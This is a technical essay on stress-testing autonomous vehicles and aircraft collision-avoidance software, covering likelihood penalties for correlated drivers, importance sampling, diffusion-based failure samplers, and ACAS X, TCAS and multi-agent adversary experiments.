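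This assumes that a larger deviation by one driver can replace a deviation by another. That is not possible in the middle-lane trap, where harder braking by the driver ahead does not close the gap on the left, so the penalty is the sum of three fixed amounts.

The last row of the table shows that the tails of each driver's distribution don't by themselves determine which failure has the smallest penalty. In that model, a single random number, drawn once for the whole scene, multiplies every driver's deviations, as fog might make all the drivers more erratic at once. Each driver taken alone still follows the same Cauchy distribution as in the row above. But the failure with the smallest penalty is again the shared one, because when one driver is erratic, the others probably are too.

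### When one event moves several drivers

The queue across three lanes showed that one event can make it wrong to multiply separate probabilities. A simpler case shows how this affects a likelihood penalty. Suppose each of three drivers brakes hard with probability 0.01 on some stretch of road. If they brake independently, all three brake hard together with probability 0.000001.

Suppose that a hazard, such as debris on the road, is present with probability 0.001 and makes each driver brake with probability 0.9. All three brake because of it with probability 0.001 × 0.9³, or about 0.0007, which is about 700 times the probability if they braked independently. If each driver brakes with probability 0.0091 when there is no hazard, each still brakes one time in a hundred overall, as before.

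The error changes which failure ranks as most likely. If the tested car also crashes when one particular driver does something with a probability of 0.0001, a search with the independent model rates that crash 100 times as likely as the triple braking. The triple braking is actually seven times as likely as that crash. The engineer would fix the wrong weakness first, and might dismiss the triple braking as something that could only happen if the drivers conspired.

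The independent model underestimates the probability more as the number of actors grows. For nine drivers it gives 10⁻¹⁸, while the hazard alone gives about 0.0004. A likelihood penalty built on independence is therefore least trustworthy for failures with many contributors, which are the failures it is meant to judge. A contributor here is a disturbed actor whose behavior was necessary for the failure.

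Assuming independence can also overestimate the probability of a coordinated failure. If the driver on the right tends to hold back whenever the driver on the left moves up, both gaps close at once less often than the product of their separate probabilities suggests. The model captures part of this dependence through the state, because p(x_t | s_t) lets each actor react to what the others did a moment earlier. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, given the state. Actors cannot react to a hazard that the simulator does not contain, because it is missing from the state.

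The obvious remedy is to make the hazard itself a disturbance. The penalty is then 6.9 log units for the debris, counted once, plus about 0.1 for each driver who brakes, for a total of 7.2 instead of 13.8. The returned path also includes the debris, so the engineer can see why the three drivers braked. This remedy covers only the causes that somebody has thought of, though a behavior model learned from recordings of whole scenes might capture some of the others. Lipkis and Agogino warn that neglecting even a small correlation between steps can make a real failure impossible to discover by random sampling.

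### Failures of different sizes

When disturbances are continuous, as accelerations are, the path likelihood of a crash that needs one driver can't be meaningfully compared with that of a crash that needs three. The behavior model gives a density, which is a probability per unit, and the path likelihood includes that unit once for every actor at every step, so the two likelihoods have different units.

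If drivers' accelerations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in the chosen unit, a driver with exactly average acceleration has a density of 0.4, and nine such drivers have a joint density of 0.4⁹, or about 0.0003. In a unit ten times as large, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the same nine drivers have a joint density of about 260,000. Adding eight average drivers to a scene with one therefore lowers the density about 1,600-fold in the first unit and raises it about 64,000-fold in the second.

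The number of steps causes the same problem. Each further step lowers the score where densities are below 1, which rewards early crashes, and raises it where they are above 1, which rewards later ones. Warner and colleagues point out that their totals for random runs cover the entire simulation, while their totals for crashes stop at the collision. The same caution applies to the densities that Lee and colleagues report for simulated near mid-air collisions.

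A fairer test compares the failure's log density with those of ordinary paths for the same actors, number of steps and units. The engineer samples several thousand such paths from the behavior model, without any search, and can then rank the failure among them by log density. The choice of units does not affect the rank, because changing units shifts every path's log density by the same amount.

This yardstick can make a coordinated failure look ordinary. When the nine Gaussian drivers share a total of 12, their path is 8 log units below the peak. Nine ordinary drivers are on average 4.5 below it, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, so roughly one ordinary moment in 15 is at least as improbable as the crash by this measure. Yet the total reaches 12 only once in 32,000 moments. The density depends on how far the drivers deviate, but not on whether they all deviate in the harmful direction.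 Each driver is 1.33 standard deviations from average, which is not unusual, but if the directions were random, all nine would deviate in the harmful direction only once in 512 tries.

A second comparison therefore has to measure how well the deviations align, for instance by counting how often the deviations in ordinary paths add up to as much as they did in the failure.

Drivers who play no part in a failure also distort the likelihood comparison. An ordinary scene with 100 drivers lies about 50 log units below the maximum likelihood, give or take 7. If a search makes one driver deviate by six standard deviations, a one-in-a-billion act, and leaves the other 99 perfectly average, the scene lies only 18 log units below the maximum and so appears more likely than ordinary traffic. The comparison should include only the drivers who contribute to the failure. The engineer can identify them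 by returning one driver at a time to normal behavior and rerunning the scenario to see whether the failure still occurs.

### The same problem in banking

Bank stress testers met this difficulty some time ago. A financial stress test estimates how much a portfolio of loans or bonds would lose if interest rates, exchange rates and other risk factors moved unfavorably. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which drafts international banking standards, wants the scenarios to be plausible and severe and to suggest ways of reducing the risk. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) describes the awkward position of managers whose alarming result comes from a highly implausible scenario.

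They first decide how implausible a scenario may be, and then search for the worst loss within that limit:

$$\min_{r}\ \text{expected profit}(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Maha}(r) \le k$$

Here r is the list of risk factor values, Maha is the Mahalanobis distance and k is the limit. Adaptive stress testing instead treats failure as the constraint and maximizes plausibility. A limit rules out some scenarios, so if a thorough search within it finds no crash, the engineer has learned something about the system under test. A search with a penalty will keep accepting penalties until it finds a crash.

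Earlier work had set the limit by probability, for instance by allowing only the central region that holds 95 percent of outcomes. Breuer and colleagues illustrate the problem with two risk managers who examine the same bonds. One uses 150 risk factors and the other uses 310, because the second divides interest rates into finer maturity bands. Both use the 95 percent region, but the second finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as high.

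This happens because a region must extend further to hold 95 percent of the outcomes when there are more factors. For Gaussian factors, it extends 13.4 standard deviations with 150 factors and 18.8 with 310, or 1.4 times as far. Breuer, in *Overcoming dimensional dependence of worst case scenarios and maximum loss*, shows that even factors irrelevant to the portfolio raise the maximum loss, and that using a fixed Mahalanobis distance removes this effect. The bystanders in the 100-driver scene are irrelevant factors of this sort.

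A fixed distance limit solves less in traffic than in banking, because extra drivers can take part in the failure. With a limit of 4, a single Gaussian driver can deviate by up to 4 units, but nine drivers who each deviate by about 1.33 units are also at distance 4, and their deviations add up to 12. The limit keeps parked cars from mattering, but it still lets a group deviate more in total than one driver can.

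Accounting for correlations between agents can make a likelihood penalty more or less lenient. Breuer and colleagues note that a combined move is more plausible when it agrees with the usual correlations than when it goes against them. If two drivers' decelerations have a correlation of 0.8, both braking by 2 units gives a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1, while one braking by 2 and the other speeding up by 2 gives 6.3. An independent model gives 2.8 for both.

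Their "loss contribution" measure also carries over well. A risk factor's loss contribution is the loss when only that factor takes its bad-scenario value and the others stay at their expected values, as a share of the full loss. If the contributions add up to less than 100 percent, part of the harm comes from the factors moving at the same time, and the analyst has to look at pairs or larger groups. In the middle-lane trap, no driver's move causes a crash by itself, so the contributions add up to zero and all the harm comes from the combination. An engineer could report this total for every failure that a joint search finds.

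They also prove that, for a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian, a scenario that stresses only some factors is most plausible when the others take their expected values given the stressed ones. For a simulation, this is a further reason to let the other drivers react instead of replaying their recorded paths.

### One path and the probability of failure

Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability that a failure will happen. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, brings methods from several fields for such problems into one framework. A 2025 talk at JuliaCon, a conference on the Julia programming language, demonstrated some of these methods on a collision avoidance problem with two aircraft.

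A path likelihood answers the second question, but people can easily mistake it for an answer to the third. Lipkis and Agogino consider the density of a single failure path meaningless in both absolute and relative terms. Worse, they think it encourages people to conclude that a system is exceptionally safe. Every individual path is improbable, including the uneventful ones, so a density of 10⁻¹⁷ is less reassuring than it sounds.

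The probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that fail, and a joint failure can often happen in many ways. Suppose one crash happens if any three of ten nearby vehicles brake together, and each particular trio does so with probability one in a million. Another crash happens if one particular driver does something with probability one in 100,000. The lone driver's crash is the most likely single path, by a factor of ten, but there are 120 possible trios, so the trio crash happens 12 times as often. Koren and colleagues argue that the most likely failure bounds the probability of any other, but this holds for individual paths, not for kinds of failure.

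Importance sampling estimates the total. Instead of drawing paths from the behavior model p, the engineer draws them from another distribution q, under which failures are common, and corrects each failure for having been made too common:

$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x^{(i)})\, \frac{p(x^{(i)})}{q(x^{(i)})}$$

The function f is 1 if the path fails and 0 otherwise. If q shifts the average of each of the nine Gaussian drivers by 1.33 units, which is the most likely failure path, about half of the runs crash. The correction gives each crash a weight of at most 1/2,981, and the weighted results average to 1 in 32,000, the correct failure probability. About 450 runs are enough to estimate it to within about 10 percent, whereas simulating directly from p would take more than 3 million.

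The most likely path is useful here because it shows where to look for failures, even though its density is not useful. An approximate path is often enough, according to *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, since random draws around it also find nearby failures.

Lipkis and Agogino tried this on a problem where the probability of failure can be calculated exactly. A small aircraft approaches a runway in gusty wind without correcting its course, and fails if it lands too far to the left or right. The true probability of failure is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. They trained a search policy for 25,000 runs and then drew 10 million runs around it, with 5 percent of the individual disturbances coming from the original model. The estimate was 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, or 19 percent too low, with a standard deviation of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³. That is impressive for an event that would occur about once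 in 2.5 trillion random simulations. Still, the estimate is less than three standard deviations above zero, and the landing lasted only ten steps.

They expect the errors to make the system look safer than it is, because a search that has learned only some of the failures underestimates the probability of failure. The estimates also get worse as runs get longer. Adding actors to a scene probably has the same effect, since there are more numbers to sample at each step.

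They warn that when a system can fail in several ways, the sampler must pick one of them for the whole run and then vary it. If it mixes a drift to the left with a drift to the right at every step, the drifts cancel out. The same warning applies to joint control, where several actors that each picked a plan separately would cancel each other out, like the adversaries who flip separate coins in the two-gate game.

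Importance sampling corrects the bias that the search introduced, but not errors in the behavior model. If the model treats the three drivers as independent, the estimated probability that they all brake together would converge on one in a million, with a narrow margin of error, even though debris on the road would make this happen 700 times as often.

### Sampling the failures themselves

Newer methods try to draw from the whole distribution of failures, so that common kinds of failure turn up often and rare kinds seldom. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, object that optimizers, adaptive stress testing among them, tend to settle on a single failure. Their target is the behavior model restricted to the paths that fail:

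$$p^\star(x) \propto \mathbf{1}[x \text{ causes failure}]\; p(x)$$

The method trains a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. It starts with ordinary disturbances, simulates them, measures how close each run came to failure, retrains the model on the closest 30 or 50 percent, and repeats until the cutoff reaches actual failure. It reportedly achieved better fidelity and variety than adaptive stress testing on problems ranging from a two-dimensional toy to an F-16 autopilot with 1,200 disturbance values per run. Checking such claims takes a lot of computation. For a simulated lunar lander that fails about once in 1.8 million runs, the random sampling used for reference took 2 billion runs and 520 days of computing time.

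Two papers apply the idea to traffic. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems (2025)* describes a model that generates collisions from any starting state of an intersection. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers (2025)* evaluates such samplers by the share of runs that collide, how well the runs match the prevalent kinds of failure, and how much of the full variety they cover. A search for the single most likely failure does not optimize for the last two measures.

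Warner and colleagues compared adaptive stress testing with a diffusion method on their truck. None of 2,000 random runs produced a collision, which by itself implies only that the collision rate is probably below 0.15 percent. Adaptive stress testing crashed the truck in 94.6 percent of 300 runs, with an average log-probability of −2,870. The diffusion method crashed it in 3.1 percent of runs, or nine times, with an average of −1,491, which was about as likely as the random runs. Some of this gap in log-probability could come from crashes happening at different times, which affects the totals. Each collision cost 2 cents of computing with adaptive stress testing and 52 cents with the diffusion method. Adaptive stress testing kept finding variations on one pattern, while the diffusion method found more varied failures. Of the diffusion method's nine collisions, four were beyond the truck's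 braking ability and five were planner failures.

In the truck tests, the disturbances were errors in one vehicle's perception. None of Delecki and colleagues' five problems involves controlling several vehicles either. In their intersection problem, the only other car follows a standard driving model, and the search disturbs how the tested car perceives it. In a scene with many disturbed drivers, a sampler of this type would reproduce the way drivers act together in the behavior model. If that model treats drivers as independent, the triple braking would be rare among the sampled failures, however many samples the engineer draws.

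## Experiments in simulated air traffic

Large airliners and cargo aircraft must carry software that tracks nearby traffic and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision looks possible. Airlines have used the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) since 1993, and the US Federal Aviation Administration developed the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) to replace it. A survey, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), describes the search for failures in such software as one of the first uses of adaptive stress testing. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) reported results for an ACAS X prototype, and Lee and colleagues later added to them. In these tests, one search controls two or three simulated pilots together and is penalized for improbable behavior. The researchers also discussed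 their findings with the engineers building ACAS X.

### One seed for every pilot

The failure in these tests is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Every simulated aircraft carries a copy of ACAS X, the system under test. Each one is also a disturbed actor, because the search influences how its pilot flies.

Each second, the search picks one random seed, which determines the airspeed, climb rate and turn rate drawn for every pilot. The draws come from an encounter model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory fitted to radar recordings of US airspace. According to Kochenderfer (2008), this model represents situations in which both aircraft carry transponders (radios that answer radar signals) and an air traffic controller would probably have stepped in beforehand.

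ACAS X typically issues its first instruction, called a resolution advisory, 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The simulated pilot continues flying as intended for five seconds and then follows the advisory perfectly. For later advisories, the delay is three seconds. While a pilot is following an advisory, the search no longer influences the climb rate, but it still influences turns and airspeed.

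These rules limit which failures the search can find. No simulated pilot can ignore an advisory and no sensor gives a wrong reading, so a failure has to come from how the pilots fly before they start to obey, from their turns and speed changes afterward, or from the advisories themselves. Londner and Moss warn in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that response models that treat all encounters alike can underestimate the risk in encounters where pilots are unlikely to respond. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, writes that validation studies have paid only limited attention to sensor errors and differences in pilot performance.

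### Why 18 and 25 are not comparable

Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions and found them in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in 100 two-aircraft encounters, so the search clearly helps. It is much harder to tell from these numbers whether the third aircraft makes ACAS X more likely to fail.

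The starting positions of the two-aircraft encounters came from the Lincoln Laboratory model. The three-aircraft encounters used the Star model, which spaces the aircraft evenly around a circle, points them all at its center, and sets the distance so that they will meet there after about 40 seconds if nobody intervenes. The search had 2,000 runs for each two-aircraft encounter and 1,000 for each three-aircraft one. Having fewer runs probably lowers the three-aircraft collision count and the converging start probably raises it, by unknown amounts. When a search finds no collision, Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed one. Even if the setups had matched, the difference between 18 and 25 collisions in 100 encounters would be little more than one standard error.

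*TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith, 2009) provides a matched comparison for the older TCAS. It drew a million random encounters from a model, without any search, and studied the 253,720 in which TCAS had to handle two intruders at once. With only the first intruder present, TCAS failed to prevent 316 near mid-air collisions and caused another 203. With the second intruder added, it failed to prevent 700 and caused 1,055, making the total about 3.4 times as high.

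Part of that increase arises because there are now two aircraft to hit instead of one. Billingsley and colleagues therefore also calculated how TCAS would do if it could deal with each intruder separately, which is physically impossible but makes a useful benchmark. TCAS would then leave 2.7 percent of the risk that an aircraft without it faces, compared with the 13.3 percent it actually left. Three-aircraft encounters are thus harder for the software even when nobody is trying to make it fail.

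### A coordination fault and a squeezed aircraft

A single search can find very different failures among three aircraft. In one, ACAS X told all three to fly at the same climb rate. The pilots obeyed, the aircraft kept closing horizontally without gaining vertical separation, and a near mid-air collision followed after 38 seconds.

The fault lies in how the aircraft coordinate. ACAS X units exchange messages in pairs, and each pair settles which aircraft will climb and which will descend. Three aircraft make three pairs with two possible outcomes each, or eight combinations. In six of these, one aircraft goes above both of the others, one goes below both, and the third gets conflicting messages. The third aircraft then stays level while the others fly around it, which is how the system normally copes. In the remaining two combinations the pairs form a circle, with A going above B, B above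 C, and C above A. Each aircraft now has one message telling it to climb and one telling it to descend, so all three stay level and keep converging. (The software does not choose directions at random, so the circle need not come up one time in four.)

The ACAS X engineers told Lee and colleagues that they already knew about this problem, and that the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it. This is good evidence that the failure is not an artifact of this particular simulator. Although one search steered all three pilots, the failure was a breakdown in coordination between the machines and did not depend on the pilots appearing to collude after they had arrived.

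In the second failure, an aircraft is flying between two others when the one above it starts to descend. ACAS X directs the middle aircraft to cross another aircraft's altitude instead of staying between the two, and a near mid-air collision follows after 39 seconds. In 2015 Lee and colleagues called this encounter "somewhat unfair as a test case", because stopping the upper aircraft from descending would probably have required ACAS X to act much earlier.

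| | Coordination fault | Squeezed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the trouble | Conflicting messages among three ACAS X units | One aircraft below, another descending from above |
| Density of the path | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Could better software prevent it? | Probably, and both teams were working on it | Unclear |
| Verdict of the researchers | Very rare but important | Extremely rare, and perhaps without a solution |

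The densities of the two paths differ by a factor of about 6 billion, or 22 log units. This comparison is fairer than most because both paths involve three aircraft and last almost equally long. It is still not exact, because the simulator stops drawing a pilot's climb rate while that pilot is obeying an advisory, and the two densities may therefore be products of different numbers of factors.

The low density of the squeezed aircraft is not a good reason to dismiss all failures of that type, because Billingsley and colleagues found a similar case in their random encounters. TCAS instructed a pilot to descend away from one intruder, then detected a second one below and instructed the pilot to level off between them. The aircraft passed too close to the second intruder. They call the example realistic and think TCAS might have prevented both near misses if it had started tracking the second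 intruder sooner. As in the middle-lane crash, avoiding a trap depends on how early the software can start to react.

### Where the experts overruled the score

Density and expert judgment agree on the two failures in the table but disagree on others. Besides using the density, Lee and colleagues grouped the collisions by hand according to what had gone wrong and judged each group by how pilots actually fly.

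Some groups were rarer than the model implied. In one, two aircraft are flying level at different altitudes, and just before they pass, one suddenly accelerates vertically toward the other. ACAS X cannot resolve the conflict in time because the pilots need several seconds to respond. But the real system also issues traffic alerts, which warn pilots of nearby aircraft well before any advisory, and the simulator leaves out their effect. A simulated pilot is therefore as likely to make a sudden move after a warning as before it. In reality, the same approach will usually set off alerts in both cockpits, a common cause that improves safety by making both pilots more careful at once.

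In another group of encounters, a pilot flies against the advisory for the whole five-second delay, then reverses and complies. Real pilots do not normally do this. It happens in the simulator because the simulated pilot keeps following randomly drawn intentions until the delay ends. ACAS X still resolved most of these encounters, and a collision usually required very aggressive flying in the wrong direction.

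Lee and colleagues also ran a version of the search that looks for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. It runs two simulators, one for each system, with the same seeds. The search returned 27,000 paths from 2,700 two-aircraft starts. In 28 of those paths, from ten starts, a near mid-air collision occurred under ACAS X only. When the search looked instead for encounters in which only TCAS fails, it found 39 such paths from 22 starts.

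One of the 28 failures has a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, the highest of any that Lee and colleagues illustrate. In it, an aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, a combination they consider very rare in operation. If the aircraft was already climbing at that rate at the start, the density would not reflect it. Another of the 28 begins with two aircraft heading away from each other but turning toward each other, and they doubt whether ordinary flight would lead to those positions.

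This paired search also gives some evidence about whether a failure is avoidable, since some software could seemingly prevent it if TCAS gets through the encounter safely. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the search steers both simulations and earns more reward when the TCAS run ends safely. The same seed can also produce different behavior in the two simulations once the systems give different advisories, so TCAS may have had more cooperative pilots.

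These judgments affect the design of ACAS X. The system could guard against sudden maneuvers by intervening earlier, but it would then issue more alerts in ordinary traffic. A team that trusted the model's probabilities would accept too many of those alerts to protect against maneuvers that pilots hardly ever make.

### The start that the score leaves out

The path likelihood leaves out the probability of the starting arrangement, and in the three-aircraft encounters the aircraft start out converging on one point. In the radar data behind the Lincoln Laboratory model, Billingsley and colleagues found 3,803 encounters in which one aircraft came into conflict with two or more others within ten seconds, compared with about 400,000 between two aircraft. About one encounter in a hundred therefore involved more than two aircraft, and including this in the score would change it by about 4.7 log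 units.

The Star model is stricter, since all three aircraft have to meet one another at evenly spaced angles. Leaving out the penalty barely changes how the coordination fault and the squeezed aircraft rank against each other, because both started from a star. But an engineer deciding whether either deserves attention before a two-aircraft failure needs to include it.

The aircraft's equipment also matters. Billingsley and colleagues gave TCAS to one aircraft and only transponders to the two intruders, because most of the real encounters were like that. The coordination fault requires three aircraft that all send coordination messages, so it could not have occurred in the most common type of three-aircraft encounter at the time. It becomes more likely as more aircraft carry TCAS. Billingsley and colleagues also found that encounters with several intruders were more frequent than expected,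 and they thought growing traffic would make them more common.

An encounter's starting conditions affect which kinds of failure a search can find, as well as how likely those failures appear. High turn rates caused some of the two-aircraft collisions but none of the three-aircraft ones, a difference Lee and colleagues attribute to the Star model of starting conditions.

The simulated encounters could start from more realistic conditions. Billingsley and colleagues first draw a two-aircraft encounter, then add a third aircraft that fits the first one's altitude, speed and motion. They chose this method because a full three-aircraft model would need at least 22 variables instead of 16, and 3,803 examples were too few to fit it. The same shortage affects the simulated pilots in Lee and colleagues' search, who follow a model learned from two-aircraft encounters. Neither that model nor the likelihood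 penalty can capture well how three real pilots behave when they all converge.

### Thirty aircraft and no likelihood term

*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) extended stress testing to much denser traffic. The system under test is a neural network that keeps aircraft apart by advising them to change speed. In each simulated episode, 30 Airbus A320s enter a sector with two crossing routes, one aircraft every four to six minutes. The adversaries replace one, two or five of them, and the network controls the rest.

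Every 12 seconds, an adversary slows down, speeds up or keeps its speed. It cannot leave its route and must stay between 156 and 346 knots. It sees its own state and those of the five nearest aircraft. All the adversaries use copies of one policy, learned through centralized training with decentralized execution. Guo and colleagues shuffle which aircraft are adversaries from one training episode to the next so that the policy cannot memorize a fixed arrangement.

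An adversary receives a reward of 1 when it comes within 3 nautical miles of the nearest aircraft, a smaller reward between 3 and 10 miles, and nothing beyond that. The nearest aircraft can be another adversary, so two adversaries that come within 3 miles of each other each receive the same reward as one that defeats the tested network. The reward also contains no likelihood term.

Guo and colleagues counted the aircraft that came into conflict with another in each episode and averaged the count over 200 episodes. They compared the result only with that of adversaries that chose speed changes at random.

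| Adversaries | All failed aircraft, learned | All failed aircraft, random | Conflicts between two tested aircraft, learned | Conflicts between two tested aircraft, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

(The last two columns count the aircraft in conflicts that involved no adversary.)

Training helps a lot with one or two adversaries and hardly at all with five. This may be because five aircraft changing speed at random already cause plenty of trouble, or because the five were poorly trained. When Guo and colleagues added a single aircraft that had lost communication and held its speed, the number of aircraft in conflicts between learned adversaries and tested aircraft rose from 4.97 to 7.41 per episode. For random adversaries it fell from 4.53 to 3.94. One steady aircraft among 30 is unlikely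 to make learned adversaries about 50% more effective, so the difference probably reflects how well each policy was trained more than the traffic.

### Did the adversaries cooperate?

Guo and colleagues believe that pooled training encourages the adversaries to cooperate in pushing the tested aircraft into unsafe moves. They base this on the number of conflicts between two tested aircraft, which no adversary can cause directly. In the tests with lost communication, learned adversaries produced more of these conflicts than random ones in nine of 12 settings.

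Several of those settings had only one adversary. With two aircraft out of communication, for example, a lone learned adversary led to 0.27 aircraft per episode in conflicts of this kind, compared with 0.11 for a lone random one. That relative gain is about as large as any group of adversaries achieved, even though a lone adversary has no others to cooperate with. A simpler explanation than cooperation is that when one aircraft slows down on a route, the tested aircraft behind it bunch up.

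With no loss of communication, in the setting with the most adversaries, five learned adversaries led to fewer conflicts between tested aircraft than five random ones (0.17 against 0.27), the opposite of the intended effect. Over 200 episodes, these figures amount to only about 17 pairs of aircraft against 27, a gap that chance could easily produce.

The reward gives little reason to expect the adversaries to cooperate. Each one's reward depends on its own distance to the nearest aircraft, so it gains nothing extra by driving two others together. Consistent with this, two learned adversaries produced 1.9 times as many failed aircraft as one did, about what they would produce if each ignored the other.

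The adversaries may still have cooperated, but comparing them with random actions can't show this, because learned adversaries can beat random actions by being individually more dangerous. A better test would train one adversary alone and place copies of it in two or five aircraft. If adversaries trained together caused more failures than the copies, the difference would come from learning to work together. Guo and colleagues could easily run this test, since they note that users can add adversaries by copying the trained policy to more aircraft.

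Some other results involve no adversarial teamwork and are easier to believe. In a test with one adversary and ten aircraft that were out of communication and held their speed, the conflicts between the ten and the tested aircraft involved 5.48 aircraft per episode. The number was 5.38 when the adversary acted at random, so the ten aircraft were enough to cause these conflicts without a trained adversary.

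Guo and colleagues also removed the adversaries and searched for harmful speed limits that applied to every aircraft. Changing only the minimum speed led to at most 1.60 failed aircraft per episode. Changing the minimum and maximum together led to as many as 5.40, slightly more than five trained adversaries had caused. Luck has probably inflated the 5.40 figure, since it is the highest result of a search. Still, real traffic does contain causes that affect many aircraft at once, as a shared speed limit does. Such a limit also leaves fewer options for a network that can only adjust speeds.

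Guo and colleagues give no comparable reason to believe that the adversaries' own behavior is realistic. The routes and speed limits keep every move physically possible, but the researchers do not measure whether a pilot would ever make such a series of speed changes. Random adversaries do not provide this evidence either, since real pilots do not pick a new speed change at random every 12 seconds.

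### Drones and AI controllers

Drone researchers have used both adaptive stress testing and adversarial training. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* applies adaptive stress testing to a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The tests are meant to guide changes during development and to support certification.

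*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) lets an adversary corrupt the GPS positions of drones in dense traffic. It compares an ordinary policy with one trained to withstand the corruption, at corruption rates from 0 to 1, using 100 episodes for each result. It counts near mid-air collisions and records the smallest distance between drones. These measures show how well a policy holds up, but not how likely a given pattern of GPS errors is. The pattern matters because one jammer can mislead many drones at once, while independent receiver faults would seldom coincide.

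Expert review can also find problems that a count of failures misses. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports how AI controllers performed in simulated exercises modeled on the assessment of human trainees. When the developers retested one of these agents in August 2025, no aircraft lost separation in any of the three final exercises, but the assessors recorded one unsafe instruction and six occasions on which the agent had not ensured separation. A search that rewards only losses of separation would have scored all seven as successes for the agent.

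## Driving experiments that shape adversaries with rewards and blame

Guo and colleagues rewarded their adversaries only for getting close to other aircraft. Researchers who test driving software have more often tried to make attackers believable by changing the reward. For example, they may reward an attacker for finishing its own journey, or only when the tested car is to blame for the crash. Such a rule limits what one driver will do, but it does not necessarily limit what several drivers do together. Most of the experiments cannot show whether it does, because they used a single attacker.

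### Attackers with somewhere to go

FailMaker, the method in Wachi's paper, trains several adversaries at once. The tested car follows a fixed route by rule and keeps its distance from the nearest vehicle. At every step t, adversary i receives

$$r_i^t = \hat r_i^t + \alpha\,\bar r_i^t$$

The first term is a personal reward for driving quickly down the middle of the road, which an adversary loses if it rams somebody. The second is an adversarial reward for making the tested car fail, which means having an accident or arriving very late. α sets the balance between them.

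FailMaker uses centralized training with decentralized execution. Each adversary has its own policy, but in training it learns from a critic, a neural network that uses the observations and actions of every agent in the scene, including the tested car, to estimate how much reward an action will bring. In the driving test, every adversary sees the true state of the scene, so separate policies do not prevent the adversaries from coordinating against the tested car.

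The tested car rarely fails at first, which leaves the adversaries little to learn from. Wachi therefore stores failed and successful runs in separate memories and draws training examples from both. He also spreads the reward for a failure over the steps that led to it, giving more to steps when the adversary was close to the tested car. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 episodes in which each car failed, on a two-lane, one-way coastal road in a 3D simulator.

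| Reward and training method | One adversary: tested car | One adversary: adversary | Two adversaries: tested car | Two adversaries: each adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.0 and 2.0 |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.1 and 98.2 |
| Both rewards | 5.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 2.5 and 2.9 |
| Both, spread over the steps | 42.3 | 1.8 | 56.7 | 1.7 and 2.1 |
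| The same, plus contributor identification | 65.6 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 3.1 and 3.3 |
| FailMaker (all of these, plus separate memories) | 78.1 | 2.8 | 84.5 | 3.2 and 3.4 |

Two pure attackers made the tested car fail in every episode, but they also failed in about 98 percent of episodes. FailMaker's pair made the car fail in 84.5 percent of episodes and failed in about 3 percent, not much more often than drivers with no hostile goal.

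The second adversary added little. If two attackers each succeeded independently in 78.1 percent of episodes, at least one would succeed in 95 percent, and FailMaker's pair fell short of that. In a simpler two-dimensional world, going from one adversary to three raised the failure rate from 95.6 to 99.2 percent. Most of the failures in these tests evidently did not require more than one adversary.

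### Rerunning the crash with fewer cars

FailMaker identifies which adversaries contributed to a failure before it assigns the adversarial reward. Wachi calls this step contributor identification. The simulator reruns the failed episode with the tested car and only one adversary at a time. An adversary that causes the failure alone is a class 1 contributor. The simulator then tests the remaining adversaries in pairs, with the same random numbers, to find class 2 contributors, which cause the failure only together with another adversary. It continues with larger groups up to a chosen class K.

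With N adversaries, class k requires up to N-choose-k reruns after every failed episode, so the work grows quickly with k. Wachi recommends a small K and argues that this has little downside in practice because traffic accidents come from interactions among a few cars.

A small K also limits coordination, although Wachi does not present it that way. He used K = 2 for the three adversaries in the two-dimensional world. The middle-lane trap needs all three drivers, so no single driver or pair would reproduce it and none of the three would count as a contributor. The trap would presumably earn no adversarial reward, so training would not reinforce it.

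Wachi's reruns test which adversaries are sufficient to cause a failure. Returning one driver at a time to normal behavior tests which are necessary, and the results can differ. If two drivers could each force the tested car off the road alone, both are class 1, but neither is necessary because the other would still have caused the failure. The middle-lane trap requires every driver, so none is sufficient alone.

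Removing a car from the scene is also different from making it drive normally. With the left-hand car gone, the left lane is open for the whole episode, whereas an ordinary driver there might have blocked it by chance. The reruns can therefore label a driver as a contributor merely for being there.

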